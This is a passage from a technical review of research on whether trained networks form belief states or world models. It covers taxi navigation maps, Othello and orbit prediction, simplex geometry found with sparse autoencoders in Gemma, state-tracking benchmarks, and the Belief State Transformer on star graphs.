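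The taxi network builds its estimate of the current location mainly from its earlier estimates, much as a belief update requires, whereas the one-layer Mess3 networks work out their state from the raw tokens each time. When the researchers removed the location signals of earlier positions from the stored keys and values, the accuracy of reading the current location fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Removing the directions for the earlier moves left it at 99.0%. With only the most recent earlier location available, accuracy was 60.0%, and it rose to 91.7% with the last six. Attention seems to pool several past estimates, so an error in one of them does less damage.

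Choosing a good move also requires the direction of the destination. The network represents this in a separate two-dimensional signal, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it, the network still made legal moves more than 99% of the time, but the share of rides that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23% for destinations at least 18 moves away.

### Why a good map produces illegal moves

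The researchers extracted 4,516 intersection directions, which have 90% of their variance in just 244 of the residual stream's 1,600 dimensions. Storing more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap is called superposition. Each intersection's direction is on average 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour, so a signal for one intersection partly activates others.

The directions for intersections overlap mostly when the intersections have the same legal moves, which is where overlap does the least harm. Manhattan's intersections have only 104 different sets of legal moves, and for 91% of intersections, the direction is closer to the average for its own set than to the average for any other. If the network briefly mistakes one intersection for another with the same legal moves, its next move is still legal, and it can then use its earlier location estimates to correct the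 mistake.

More serious errors occur when the signal for the true intersection weakens and activity along the other directions grows. This happens mainly on rides unlike those in training. Random walks don't get far, so the shortest route between the start and end of a typical training ride was only 9 moves, while the pairs used to reconstruct the map were typically 32 moves apart. States at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go made up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the states in the reconstruction test, where they accounted for 57% of the illegal moves. When Teoh and colleagues used the taxi data to study an added training objective called next-latent prediction, they changed the test pairs so that they wouldn't require longer routes than the training data did.

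Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves by cause. In 25% of cases, the strongest signal belonged to a wrong intersection whose direction overlapped with the right one. In 24%, the right intersection had the strongest signal, but others still led to an illegal move. In 29%, the true signal was so weak that an unrelated intersection dominated. Another 16% came late in long rides, after a signal that promotes giving up had appeared. Clearing the unwanted activity reduced the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the category. The researchers could also cause illegal moves in states without these faults by weakening the true signal and adding noise.

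The compression failures had a similar origin. The researchers examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, they could read the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, so the failures arose later, during the continuations. They then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The score was 0.983 when the destination was at most 4 moves away and 0.167 when it was more than 60 moves away.

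Finally, they added the direction for the correct intersection at layer 11 after every move. The share of long rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on the harder detour test, which usually forces the taxi onto the least likely legal turn, rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. These gains show that a weak location signal causes some of the failures. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed even though the experimenters supplied the true location at each step, either because the edit is an imperfect repair or because something else also goes wrong.

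The behavioural result still holds after the reanalysis, but its explanation changes. The network still gives different predictions for some continuations after two routes to the same state, so it doesn't behave like a minimal belief state. The routes leave different location estimates in the key-value cache, which probably contribute to the different predictions. A behavioural test can establish that such contradictions occur and how often, but not whether they come from the map, the location estimate or the choice of move. Probes and edits can separate these causes, but they don't measure how reliable the network will be on a new kind of ride. Agreement between two routes doesn't show that the network is reliable either, because it can make the same mistakes after both. For example, early in training, the smaller network had a compression score of 0.404 when fewer than 2% of its rides stayed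 on real streets.

### Poor maps from efficient routes

The good map was in a network trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to the other taxi networks, and most of the original criticism holds for those trained on shortest paths:

| Training routes | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Street connections read by probe | Long rides without an illegal move | Detour success | Compression |
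|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 0.101 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 0.054 |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.524 |
| Random walks, smaller network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.523 |

The figures for intersections depend on the method. On one test of the shortest-path network, the averaged directions identified the right intersection 53.9% of the time, while an ordinary linear probe identified it 92.3% of the time. This agrees with the probe result that Vafa and colleagues reported, so the network does hold a good deal of information about the taxi's location. But edits along the probe's directions redirected the next move in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for the averaged directions. The same edits worked in more than 80% of scenes on the random-walk networks. As with Mess3,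 the directions that are best for reading a state can be poor for changing it. The choice of method less easily explains the low scores for street connections and the collapse under detours.

What the routes cover matters more than the amount of data, which doesn't explain the difference. The network trained on shortest paths with traffic processed about 8.4 billion tokens over five passes, while the large random-walk network processed 4.7 billion in a single pass. A shortest path never doubles back or wanders off and recovers, so a network can predict such paths without representing what would happen if the taxi did. In principle, it could even determine the next turn from the origin, the destination and the number of moves so far, without tracking the current intersection. Baltieri and colleagues describe this limitation for states learned from recorded behaviour. Most practical data sets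 record people with a purpose, so they resemble the shortest paths more than the random walks.

Even the random-walk networks use their maps unreliably outside the range of their training. The smaller network's map was about as good as the larger one's, but it got the location wrong only about a third as often, perhaps because it was trained on six passes over the data. It still failed on more than a fifth of the detour rides. A network that tracks its location incorrectly on long trips gives unreliable directions even if its map is right.

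### Learning a new task from a few examples

The taxi tests examine a network's predictions on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks briefly on new tasks and tested how they generalised. They reasoned that a network that organises its inputs by the true state should easily learn new functions of that state. They call the method an inductive bias probe, where inductive bias means a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.

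When there are finitely many states, the researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences, record its predictions on other sequences, and repeat this with 100 different labellings. Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the prediction for sequence $x$ after training on data set $D$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the true state. The two scores are based on the probabilities

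$$P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big), \qquad P\big(\hat m_D(x) \ne \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big),$$

rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A high value on the left means that the network respects the state, and a high value on the right means that it distinguishes different states.

A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 for respecting the board and 0.624 for distinguishing boards. The same architecture without that training scored 0.708 and 0.843. By these measures, next-move training did not bring the network closer to treating the board as its state. On an easier task, in which a walker moves along a line with five positions, training raised the transformer's score for respecting the state from 0.268 to 0.483, while an LSTM scored 0.782.

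However, random labels may be an unfair test for Othello. They can be unrelated for two boards that differ in a single disc, while a network that represents each tile separately would tend to label such boards alike. Training on moves helped a great deal on tasks with a natural rule. When the new task was to tell which player had more discs, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

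Vafa and colleagues also looked at which states the networks confused. The transformer's score for distinguishing pairs of different Othello boards was 0.458 when the two boards allowed the same next moves and 0.625 when they didn't. The recurrent networks and state-space models showed the same pattern, as did all the networks on the walker task. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right legal moves.

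The taxi results show that a network can group states by their legal moves without merging them. The random-walk network places intersections with the same exits close together, yet the taxi's exact intersection can still be read from its activations. Beckmann and colleagues followed the smaller network through training and found that it first learned the legal moves, which it needed to predict the next token, and only later the distinctions that matter further ahead. After 3,000 steps, its activations gave the complete set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections were individually readable at the 90% standard. After 30,000 steps, 95% were individually readable. A network that stops training early, or whose data rarely depends on those later distinctions, might never learn them.

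### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets and star at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, and could continue orbits for long stretches.

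They then fine-tuned it to predict simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. It generalised poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They also gave it the gravitational force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. Finally, they trained it on force magnitudes in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve the distance. A simple method with access to the true state recovered the correct law from the same data.

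A belief state for orbits doesn't have to include every quantity in Newton's formula. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so perfect prediction of its positions doesn't require it. But the researchers' other tests suggest that this isn't the main reason the network's formula was wrong. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces within each orbit, which removes the masses from the task. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses, and the formula was still wrong.

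Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and report that a linear probe on the unchanged network could recover the inverse-square relation, with a correlation above 0.90 in tests on unfamiliar conditions. Evaluation by fine-tuning could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. During fine-tuning, the activations in the deeper layers stopped resembling the original ones, and the network came to rely on constants such as mass and neglect changing quantities such as distance and speed.

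So a failure after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the information was missing. But the original question was how the network would handle a new task, and if it discards useful information as soon as it starts learning one, that is a real limitation. Being able to read a physical quantity from a network also doesn't guarantee that its forecasts are good. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained models of planets and pendulums with additional physical targets and found that more accurate readouts of physical quantities did not automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

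In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame part of the failure on the tokens. Each of the 7,000 coordinate bins starts with an unrelated random vector, so the network has to learn which bins are close in space from data. In the published network, a linear map from these vectors to the true coordinates had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a few blurred clusters. Liu and colleagues therefore trained small transformers that receive and predict coordinates as ordinary numbers, on planets that all orbit the same fixed sun.

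The networks' representations depended on their context length. When the networks had access to the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the elliptical orbit with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, and the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. With only the last two positions, the $R^2$ for the force rose to about 0.999 and that for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. The paper describes the long-context network as Keplerian, because it fits a curve to past positions as Kepler did, and the short-context network as Newtonian.

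Both descriptions can support a belief state. When every planet orbits the same sun, the current position and velocity determine the ellipse, and the ellipse together with the current position and direction of travel determines the velocity. The two descriptions therefore encode the same information in different coordinates, as the core tests and hidden-state beliefs do for Zero-One-Random. The force in these simulations depends only on the current position, so finding it in the activations doesn't show that the network has more information about the future. The Keplerian network made better long-range forecasts because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors than a calculation from the last two points. Training for accurate prediction therefore does little to make a transformer with a long context represent forces, even if it represents the state of the orbit well.

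## Evidence from language models and natural text

Researchers can compare a network's activations with the true state of a taxi route or a planetary orbit, but ordinary text has no known state to compare them with. Someone reading a news article is uncertain about many hidden things, such as who wrote it and what the writer wants to prove, but nobody has a list of these variables or knows how likely they are to change. Nobody can calculate the distribution over all future text either, so there is no exact belief to fit a probe to.

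Researchers have therefore searched for shapes that resemble belief states, without knowing what those shapes represent. They have also added their own hidden variable to ordinary-looking text, given language models artificial sequences to continue, and asked models to interpret a story.

### Searching Gemma-2-9B for simplexes

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to search Gemma-2-9B, an open Google language model with about nine billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A number called a latent gives each direction's strength in the current vector. The dictionary for layer 20 has 16,384 directions, of which only about 68 are active on a typical token. People can often tell from examples what a latent responds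 to, such as dates or quoted speech.

If Gemma represents beliefs as the Mess3 networks did, a small group of dictionary directions should together trace out a triangle, or a simplex with more corners if there are more than three states. Levinson sorted the directions into 512 groups, and separately into 768, so that each group lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. He then used a second network to fit a simplex to each group's share of the activations. The fit describes each token position by nonnegative weights on the corners that add up to one. Thirteen groups, with 4 to 26 directions each, looked enough like simplexes to test further; eleven had three corners and two had four. Levinson also tried the method on a small transformer trained on five known hidden processes, like the one Shai and colleagues used to study factored beliefs. The method found a separate group for each process,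 and the groups predicted the true beliefs with an average $R^2$ of 0.61.

Activations can form a triangle without representing a belief. Suppose one latent is active in first-person text, another in second-person text and a third in third-person text. The points could then cover a triangle even if the model uses the latents as separate features and never represents a mixture of possibilities. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact. If the corner weights are a real mixture, together they should predict the next token better than any single latent does. For each group, Levinson took the 50 tokens whose probability varied most and fitted linear models of Gemma's log-probability for each token, first from the corner weights and then from each latent alone. Levinson tested positions near the corners and positions in the interior separately. The interior is the harder test, because near a corner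 one specialised latent can account for most of the prediction.

Three of the 13 groups passed near the corners and four in the interior. Two passed both, so five groups passed at least one version of the test. The table shows how many of the 50 tokens the corner weights predicted better than the best single latent did:

| Suggested meaning of the corners | Near the corners | Interior |
|---|---|---|
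| Content words, function words, specialised terms | 100% | 100% |
| Simple, formal and complex syntax | 100% | 58% |
| Third, first and second person | 98% | 16% |
| Simple, formal third-person and instructional text | 0% | 84% |
| Function words, nouns, predicates | 0% | 100% |

Levinson also tested three comparison groups of randomly chosen latents that had met the same geometric screening criteria. None passed the test that five of the 13 real groups passed, but the comparison is small. If five passes were distributed at random among the 16 groups, all five would land on real groups 29% of the time. The study's p-values, some below $10^{-15}$, show that nearly all tokens within a group favoured the corner weights, but those 50 results come from the same passages of text.

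The test can also give false positives and false negatives. The corner weights summarise up to 26 latents, so they may outperform any single latent by combining several unrelated features. Levinson raises this possibility for the group in the first row. A real belief could also fail the test, because under a belief a token's probability is the weighted average of its probabilities in the different states, but its log probability is generally not the weighted average of its log probabilities. For example, a token with probability 0.1 in one state and 0.001 in another has probability 0.0505 when the two states are equally likely. The natural log of 0.0505 is −3.0, whereas a straight line between the two corners gives −4.6.

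In a further experiment, Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the text that followed matched the corner's description. The group for grammatical person scored highest, at 0.419, and was the only one to do well on both prediction and steering. The random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358, which overlaps with most of the real groups' scores. In the grammatical person group, the judge recognised the second-person corner in only 6.9% of text without steering, and the clear effects were all between first and third person. The best candidate for a triangle may therefore be a line between those two corners. Levinson had left two-cornered shapes out of the search because a line is no different from an ordinary linear feature.

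Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, mainly because there is no labelled text that gives the correct weights. The evidence also comes from a single layer of one model, and the tests don't check whether the weights change from token to token as Bayes' rule requires. That check would be hard without knowing the hidden states.

### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known variable to generated text to supply the true belief that natural text lacks. A small version of Gemma generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. At every token, Jerpelea added one of eight unrelated sparse-autoencoder directions to the model's activations, strongly enough to influence word choice without spoiling the text. A Markov chain on a ring selected the direction. At each step, the chain stayed where it was with probability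 0.95 or moved to one of its two neighbours with probability 0.025 each, so it remained in a state for about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters, starting from random weights, to predict the next token in these documents.

Jerpelea knew the chain and could run Gemma under each of the eight directions, which makes the exact belief computable. If $P_j$ is Gemma's next-token distribution under direction $j$ and $T_{ij}$ the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, then

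$$b_t(j) \propto P_j(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}) \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\, T_{ij}.$$

The formula works only if earlier steering affects later tokens solely through the visible text. To ensure this, Jerpelea rebuilt Gemma's key-value cache at every token, with steering turned off.

A linear probe on the new network's best layer recovered this belief with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The state with the highest estimated probability was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. Some gap is expected, because the ideal observer uses Gemma's exact probabilities and the network had only the text.

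Jerpelea also trained two control networks, one of them on documents that Gemma wrote without steering. That network's activations gave a low $R^2$ for the belief, but they identified the state more often than chance because the eight directions also occur in normal language. The network is a better control than an untrained one because it has learned everything about the text except the planted variable. Much of the $R^2$ of 0.49 must therefore come from training on that variable.

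The other control network trained on text with the same eight directions and the same probability of staying, but the variable could jump to any of the other seven states with equal probability. On the ring documents, this network reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 and identified the state 52% of the time, although it had never trained on such documents. Most of the main result therefore doesn't depend on knowing how the variable moves. Each token provides roughly 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the current state, which adds up to 1 to 2 nats over 20 tokens. Identifying one of eight equally likely states takes 2.08 nats, so a network can infer much about the state just by recognising how the current direction affects recent words.

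The second control may still be tracking beliefs well, but for the different HMM it learned, whose correct beliefs closely resemble those for the ring. In this comparison, knowledge of the ring adds about 0.08 to $R^2$. That knowledge matters most just after a move. An observer who was certain of state 3 gives state 4 a probability of 0.025 at the next step on the ring, but only 0.007 if jumps can go anywhere. This is a difference of 1.25 nats in log probability, equal to the evidence from 13 to 25 tokens. On text from before the variable's first move, where the ring should matter little, the two networks did equally well. Testing an ideal observer with the wrong chain on the ring documents would show how large a gap to expect.

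The main network's activations give more direct evidence that it learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged them for each of the eight states, again using only text from before the first move, so that traces of the previous state couldn't produce a ring by themselves. In one plane, the averages followed a circle that accounted for 38% of their variation. Of the 2,520 ways to order eight states around a ring, the true order fitted best. In both control networks, it fitted no better than a typical order. The arrangement of the states may be closely connected to the geometry of beliefs about them, though Jerpelea treats the two as separate. An observer who knows the ring always keeps some probability on the neighbouring states in case the variable has just moved, so average beliefs would form a ring too.

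The experiment extends the Mess3 result to a network that must also learn the other patterns in the text, such as grammar and topics. But as with Mess3, any good next-token predictor has to infer the hidden variable, so the result doesn't show whether the network keeps information that is useful only for predicting later tokens. As Jerpelea acknowledges, the experiment also can't show that natural language contains such variables, only that a transformer infers one when the text contains it.

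### HMM sequences in a prompt

Pretrained language models can also predict sequences from an HMM they have never seen, if the prompt contains enough of the sequence. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* tested 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 HMMs, each with four hidden states. As the sequence grew to thousands of symbols, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who knew the HMM's parameters. The models had to infer both the HMM and its current state from the same sequence.

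The study compared these predictions with those of known algorithms, and none matched them in every setting. It confidently ruled out the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard method for fitting a complete HMM to data, because Baum–Welch did well on short sequences where the models were still improving. Two other approaches remained plausible. Spectral methods count single symbols, pairs and triples, and use the counts to build a state that they update at each step, much like a belief. N-gram methods learn from the sequence how to weight the last few symbols and carry no state forward.

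To see which approach fits better, the researchers looked inside Qwen-3-1.7B, one of the smaller models. On a three-state HMM, they applied a linear probe to the 243 directions in which the activations varied most. The probe recovered the ideal observer's belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onward, and the plotted beliefs showed a noisy version of the fractal that Shai and colleagues had found. The researchers then replaced the activation at the latest position with one from a different sequence and checked whether the prediction changed to match.

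They did this for two kinds of process. In one, the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, so predicting well required combining many symbols. In the other, the latest symbol almost revealed the state. For the slow process, the probe could read the belief in the first three layers, but replacing the entire vector there didn't redirect the prediction. Later layers could probably still retrieve the original symbols through attention, since the edit changed only one position. Edits in later layers did redirect the prediction. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences less well, a probe could also read the belief, but replacing the vector had no effect at any layer.

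The researchers applied the same test to quantities from the other algorithms. In the slow process, a prediction based on the latest symbol alone was easy to read from the activations, but changing it had almost no effect. Changing a prediction based on the last four symbols had a clearly stronger effect than changing either the one-symbol prediction or the spectral state. The paper concludes that the models use something like a weighted window of recent symbols instead of optimal step-by-step inference, even when a longer memory would predict better.

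The evidence against an updated state is weaker than the evidence against using only the latest symbol. The n-gram quantity is already a set of scores for the next symbol, so editing it is close to editing the output directly, whereas the spectral state must still be converted into a prediction. Edits to the ideal observer's belief also worked in the later layers, and all these tests measured only next-symbol prediction.

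### Stories and number sequences

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave a language model short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how well each of six emotions applied to the story so far. In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole, and the sadness rating rises when he finds a group of frightened creatures further down. When he rescues them, the happiness rating rises and the sadness rating falls.

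Separately, they recorded the model's activations at the end of each sentence without asking any question. Linear probes on these activations predicted the ratings well. The distances between emotions in the activations also correlated at 0.92 with the distances between them in the ratings. Adding a direction for an emotion to the activations shifted the ratings throughout the story. The activations at the end of a sentence therefore contain a good deal of information about the story's mood before anyone asks about it, and the model can use this information to answer.

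*Meandering on Manifolds*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of the same work, identifies the model as Llama 3.1 8B and describes each moment in a story as a belief state, meaning a distribution over a space of concepts. But Bigelow and colleagues compute each rating by averaging the possible answers, weighted by the model's probability for each, so the ratings don't preserve a distribution. A story that is certainly somewhat sad and one that is equally likely to be very sad or not sad at all could both get a 5. Six emotion ratings are also far from enough to predict the rest of a story. They are at most one part of a belief state, and nobody knows what an ideal reader's ratings would be.

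Number sequences make a cleaner test. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gave a language model random numbers from a normal distribution. According to Jerpelea, the model tracked the distribution's mean and variance and adapted when they changed. When the mean and variance are fixed, the count, sum and sum of squares of the numbers so far are a sufficient statistic, so an experimenter would know exactly which compact belief state to look for. The study found that the activations for different means and spreads lay on a curved sheet, which wasn't just the sum of one curve for the mean and another for the spread. This differs from the factored beliefs of Shai and colleagues, where each hidden process had its own directions. Because the sheet is curved, moving activations in a straight line can take them off it, which may be why some edits along probe directions work badly. The results so far cover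 only numerical settings.

### Maps that models form but don't use

A language model can represent the structure of its context and still be unable to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 experiment in which Park and others placed an unrelated word in each cell of a grid and gave a model the words visited on a random walk. After enough steps, the model's vectors for these words formed a similar grid, with neighbouring words close together. The belief state in this task includes the layout as well as the walker's current position, because the model has to infer the layout from the context.

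Lepori and colleagues tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on walks between neighbouring words arranged in a grid or a line. When the walk was at the beginning of the model's own reply, the models reliably continued it with a neighbouring word. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message, because they then had to apply what they had learned after several intervening tokens. Their vectors reflected the layout at least as well in this case, so a missing representation of the layout doesn't explain the worse performance.

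In another test, the models saw a walk and then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two cells below it. They then had to apply the rule to a new word. They were right about 40% of the time on a four-by-four grid and generally did worse on larger grids. When Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule can't fully explain the failures. The words' vectors also resembled the grid less in the examples than in the walk.

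The map may be a by-product of lookup. To continue a walk, a model only needs an induction head to look up which words followed the current one earlier. Mixing the vectors of neighbouring words in this way would bring them closer together and produce a grid, but it wouldn't give the model a procedure for moving two cells down.

Lepori and colleagues also tested reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some did well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. They examined two Gemini models further, and both solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. Newer models may do better.

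### Following changing facts through long documents

A belief state for a long document would have to include facts that change. The Allen Institute for AI's announcement *StateBench* (2026) gives the example of a mystery novel in which John gives Mary a knife just before a murder. A reader who missed this would suspect the wrong person. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal built the StateBench benchmark, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* uses it to test both existing language models and small networks trained for the task.

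StateBench has four kinds of update. In one, a variable keeps its first value, and in another, it takes the latest one, so in both cases a model only needs to find the right statement. The other two, additions and swaps, require the model to combine many updates.

Existing models are much better at finding updates than at combining them. Two open 7-billion-parameter models, one a transformer and the other a transformer with recurrent layers, did well when variables kept their first value and reached about 90% accuracy when new values replaced old ones. On swaps, they were no better than chance at any document length. The study also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, all released in September 2026. These models did well on both search tasks, where values are kept or replaced, but their accuracy on additions and swaps fell to chance when documents reached between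 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The theoretical limits on a transformer's depth don't explain all of this. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) points out that they apply only to the part of StateBench with swaps, so the failures on additions must have other causes. Some of these failures may come from trouble reading the updates. The benchmark presents the same updates in six formats, including code and spreadsheet cells, and small models that were almost perfect in one format could be close to chance in another. In a separate test with swaps in a fixed format, *Learning to Read Events* used a simple text pattern to pick out each swap and a program to apply it. This solved all 15 documents and took about a quarter of a millisecond for 1,000 swaps. Such a program only has to store the current values, so its belief state is very compact.

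Combining updates also matters in real code. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* counted the steps in short Python programs from another benchmark at which changing a variable could alter the final result. Many programs had very few such steps, like the search tasks, but many others had a large number.

A model's success at finding the latest update is not evidence that it keeps a compact state, because attention can look the update up. The paper proves that such a lookup is possible for an idealised attention head that attends only to the position with the highest score. Each position's key has one component that marks whether the token assigns a value and a smaller one that increases with position. The last assignment therefore has the highest score, and the head copies its value. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that language models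 do not incrementally track world states across tokens in texts with several changes.

Success at combining updates would show more, because the model has to calculate the result somewhere. But it might do so only after reading the question, by attending to the earlier updates. A reasoning model can also write down the values as it goes, in which case the current state is in that text and need not be in any single activation vector. To test for a compact state, an experimenter could let a model read the document, block attention to every position in it except the last, and then ask about each variable.

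## Training objectives that force a belief state

Ordinary next-token training lets a transformer look up past tokens when it needs them, so its final vector at each position doesn't have to summarise the past. Some researchers have changed the training objective to require this summary. Comparing their networks with ordinary ones helps show what next-token training leaves out. But each new objective also gives the network more to learn from every sequence, which could improve its performance whether or not it forms a belief state.

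### Predicting from both ends

The Belief State Transformer, which Hu and colleagues introduced, has two encoders. The forward encoder $F$ reads the beginning of a sequence and summarises it in one vector. The backward encoder $B$ does the same for the end of the sequence, reading from right to left. Between the two lies a gap of one or more tokens, and a small output network predicts the first and last tokens of the gap from the two vectors. For a beginning $x_{1:t}$ and an ending $x_{t+k:T}$, the loss is

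$$-\log T_n\big(x_{t+1} \mid F(x_{1:t}), B(x_{t+k:T})\big) - \log T_p\big(x_{t+k-1} \mid F(x_{1:t}), B(x_{t+k:T})\big),$$

where $T_n$ and $T_p$ are the output network's probabilities for the next and the previous token. Training covers all pairs of beginnings and endings, including the empty ending. When the trained model simply continues a text, it uses the vector for the empty ending, which it can compute once in advance, so it doesn't need to run the backward encoder again. It does run that encoder to fill the gap before a given ending, or to score several candidate texts.

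The output network receives information about the beginning only through the forward vector, so this loss penalises the shared vectors that other objectives allow. In a data set with the sequences ACA and BCB, a next-token predictor can use the same vector after A and after B, because C follows both. The Belief State Transformer needs different vectors, because when the ending is empty it must predict the last token of the sequence, which differs between the two. With the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, a model that predicts each future token separately can use the same vector after D and after S. The Belief State Transformer again needs different vectors, because if the ending is A, the missing token is A after D and B after S.

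Hu and colleagues prove that the forward vector of a perfect model is always a belief state. They write the probability of the rest of the sequence from back to front:

$$P(x_{t+1:T}\mid x_{1:t}) = P(x_T\mid x_{1:t})\,P(x_{T-1}\mid x_{1:t},x_T)\cdots P(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t},x_{t+2:T}).$$

The model supplies every factor by predicting the last token from the forward vector and an empty ending, then the second-to-last token from the forward vector and a one-token ending, and so on. The backward vectors depend only on the ending tokens chosen so far, so all of the model's information about the past comes from $F(x_{1:t})$.

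Fill-in-the-middle, an older method, also trains a model to connect a beginning to an ending, but it puts both into the input of a single ordinary transformer. The model can then attend to the original tokens, so no single vector has to hold all the information in them.

### Star graphs

Hu and colleagues tested their model mainly on star graphs, a task that Bachmann and Nagarajan devised in 2024 to expose a weakness of next-token training. A star graph $G(d, l)$ has $d$ paths leaving one start node, each with $l$ nodes including the start. The model receives a shuffled list of the graph's edges, the start, and a goal at the end of one path, and must output the path from the start to the goal. For example, if the edges are 3→9, 7→5, 5→2 and 7→3, the start is 7 and the goal is 2, the answer is 7, 5, 2.

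Only the first step requires a choice. During training, the network receives the correct earlier nodes when it predicts the next one. Once it has the 5, it can find the edge that begins with 5 and copy the node at the other end, without using the goal. Next-token models quickly learn this shortcut. They then choose the first step at random and follow that path to its end, so they reach the goal with probability $1/d$.

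Guessing the first step at random gives a loss of $\log d$, so a network that does this is still well above the lowest possible next-token loss. A perfect next-token predictor would solve the task, and Hu and colleagues note that transformers can represent the solution. Training can therefore fail to find a good predictor on star graphs, which is a different problem from the one in ACA and BCB, where even a perfect predictor can lack a belief state.

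To explain the failure, Hu and colleagues show that choosing the first step can be as hard as computing parity, or deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. Suppose the start node 0 leads to nodes 1 and −1, and the two paths continue through nodes 2 and −2, 3 and −3, and 4 and −4. After each of the first three pairs, the paths switch sides if a bit is 1 and stay on their own sides if it is 0. With the bits 1, 0, 1, the path to node 4 is 0, 1, −2, −3, 4. The two crossings cancel out, so the path starts on the same side as the goal. With an odd number of crossings, it would start at −1.

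Parity is hard for gradient descent to learn because knowing all but one of the bits gives no information about the answer. Researchers conjecture that the number of examples needed to learn it grows exponentially with the number of bits. The argument from parity uses specially labelled graphs, whereas the experiments label the nodes at random, so it makes the difficulty plausible but doesn't prove it for the graphs in the experiments.

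Predicting previous tokens makes the task easier to learn. Every node except the start has exactly one incoming edge, so the network can look up a node's predecessor as easily as its successor. The output network doesn't receive the edges as input, so the forward vector at the start node must contain the path, or enough of the graph to work it out, which makes the first step easy to predict.

With 8 million training graphs and labels from 1 to 50, the Belief State Transformer solved $G(2,5)$, $G(5,5)$ and $G(2,20)$. The ordinary transformer's accuracy was no better than $1/d$, and fill-in-the-middle also did poorly. A network that had to predict the whole path at once, without seeing any nodes on it, solved only $G(2,5)$. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) also finds that predicting several tokens works on a small two-path graph where next-token prediction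 fails.

When Hu and colleagues then removed either the previous-token prediction or the backward encoder from their model, it fell back to guessing. This fits the theorem, whose proof uses both. But each removal also takes away training signals that help the network avoid the parity problem. The full model makes predictions for every pair of beginning and ending, so the number of predictions grows with the square of the sequence length.

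On $G(2,5)$, small neural-network probes could recover all later nodes of the path from the Belief State Transformer's vector, but not from the ordinary transformer's. This comparison is weak evidence about next-token training in general, because the ordinary transformer had not learned to find the path. The probes also recovered more of the graph description from the Belief State Transformer. Part of that description is irrelevant to the answer, so the model's belief state probably wasn't minimal.

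### Predicting the next vector

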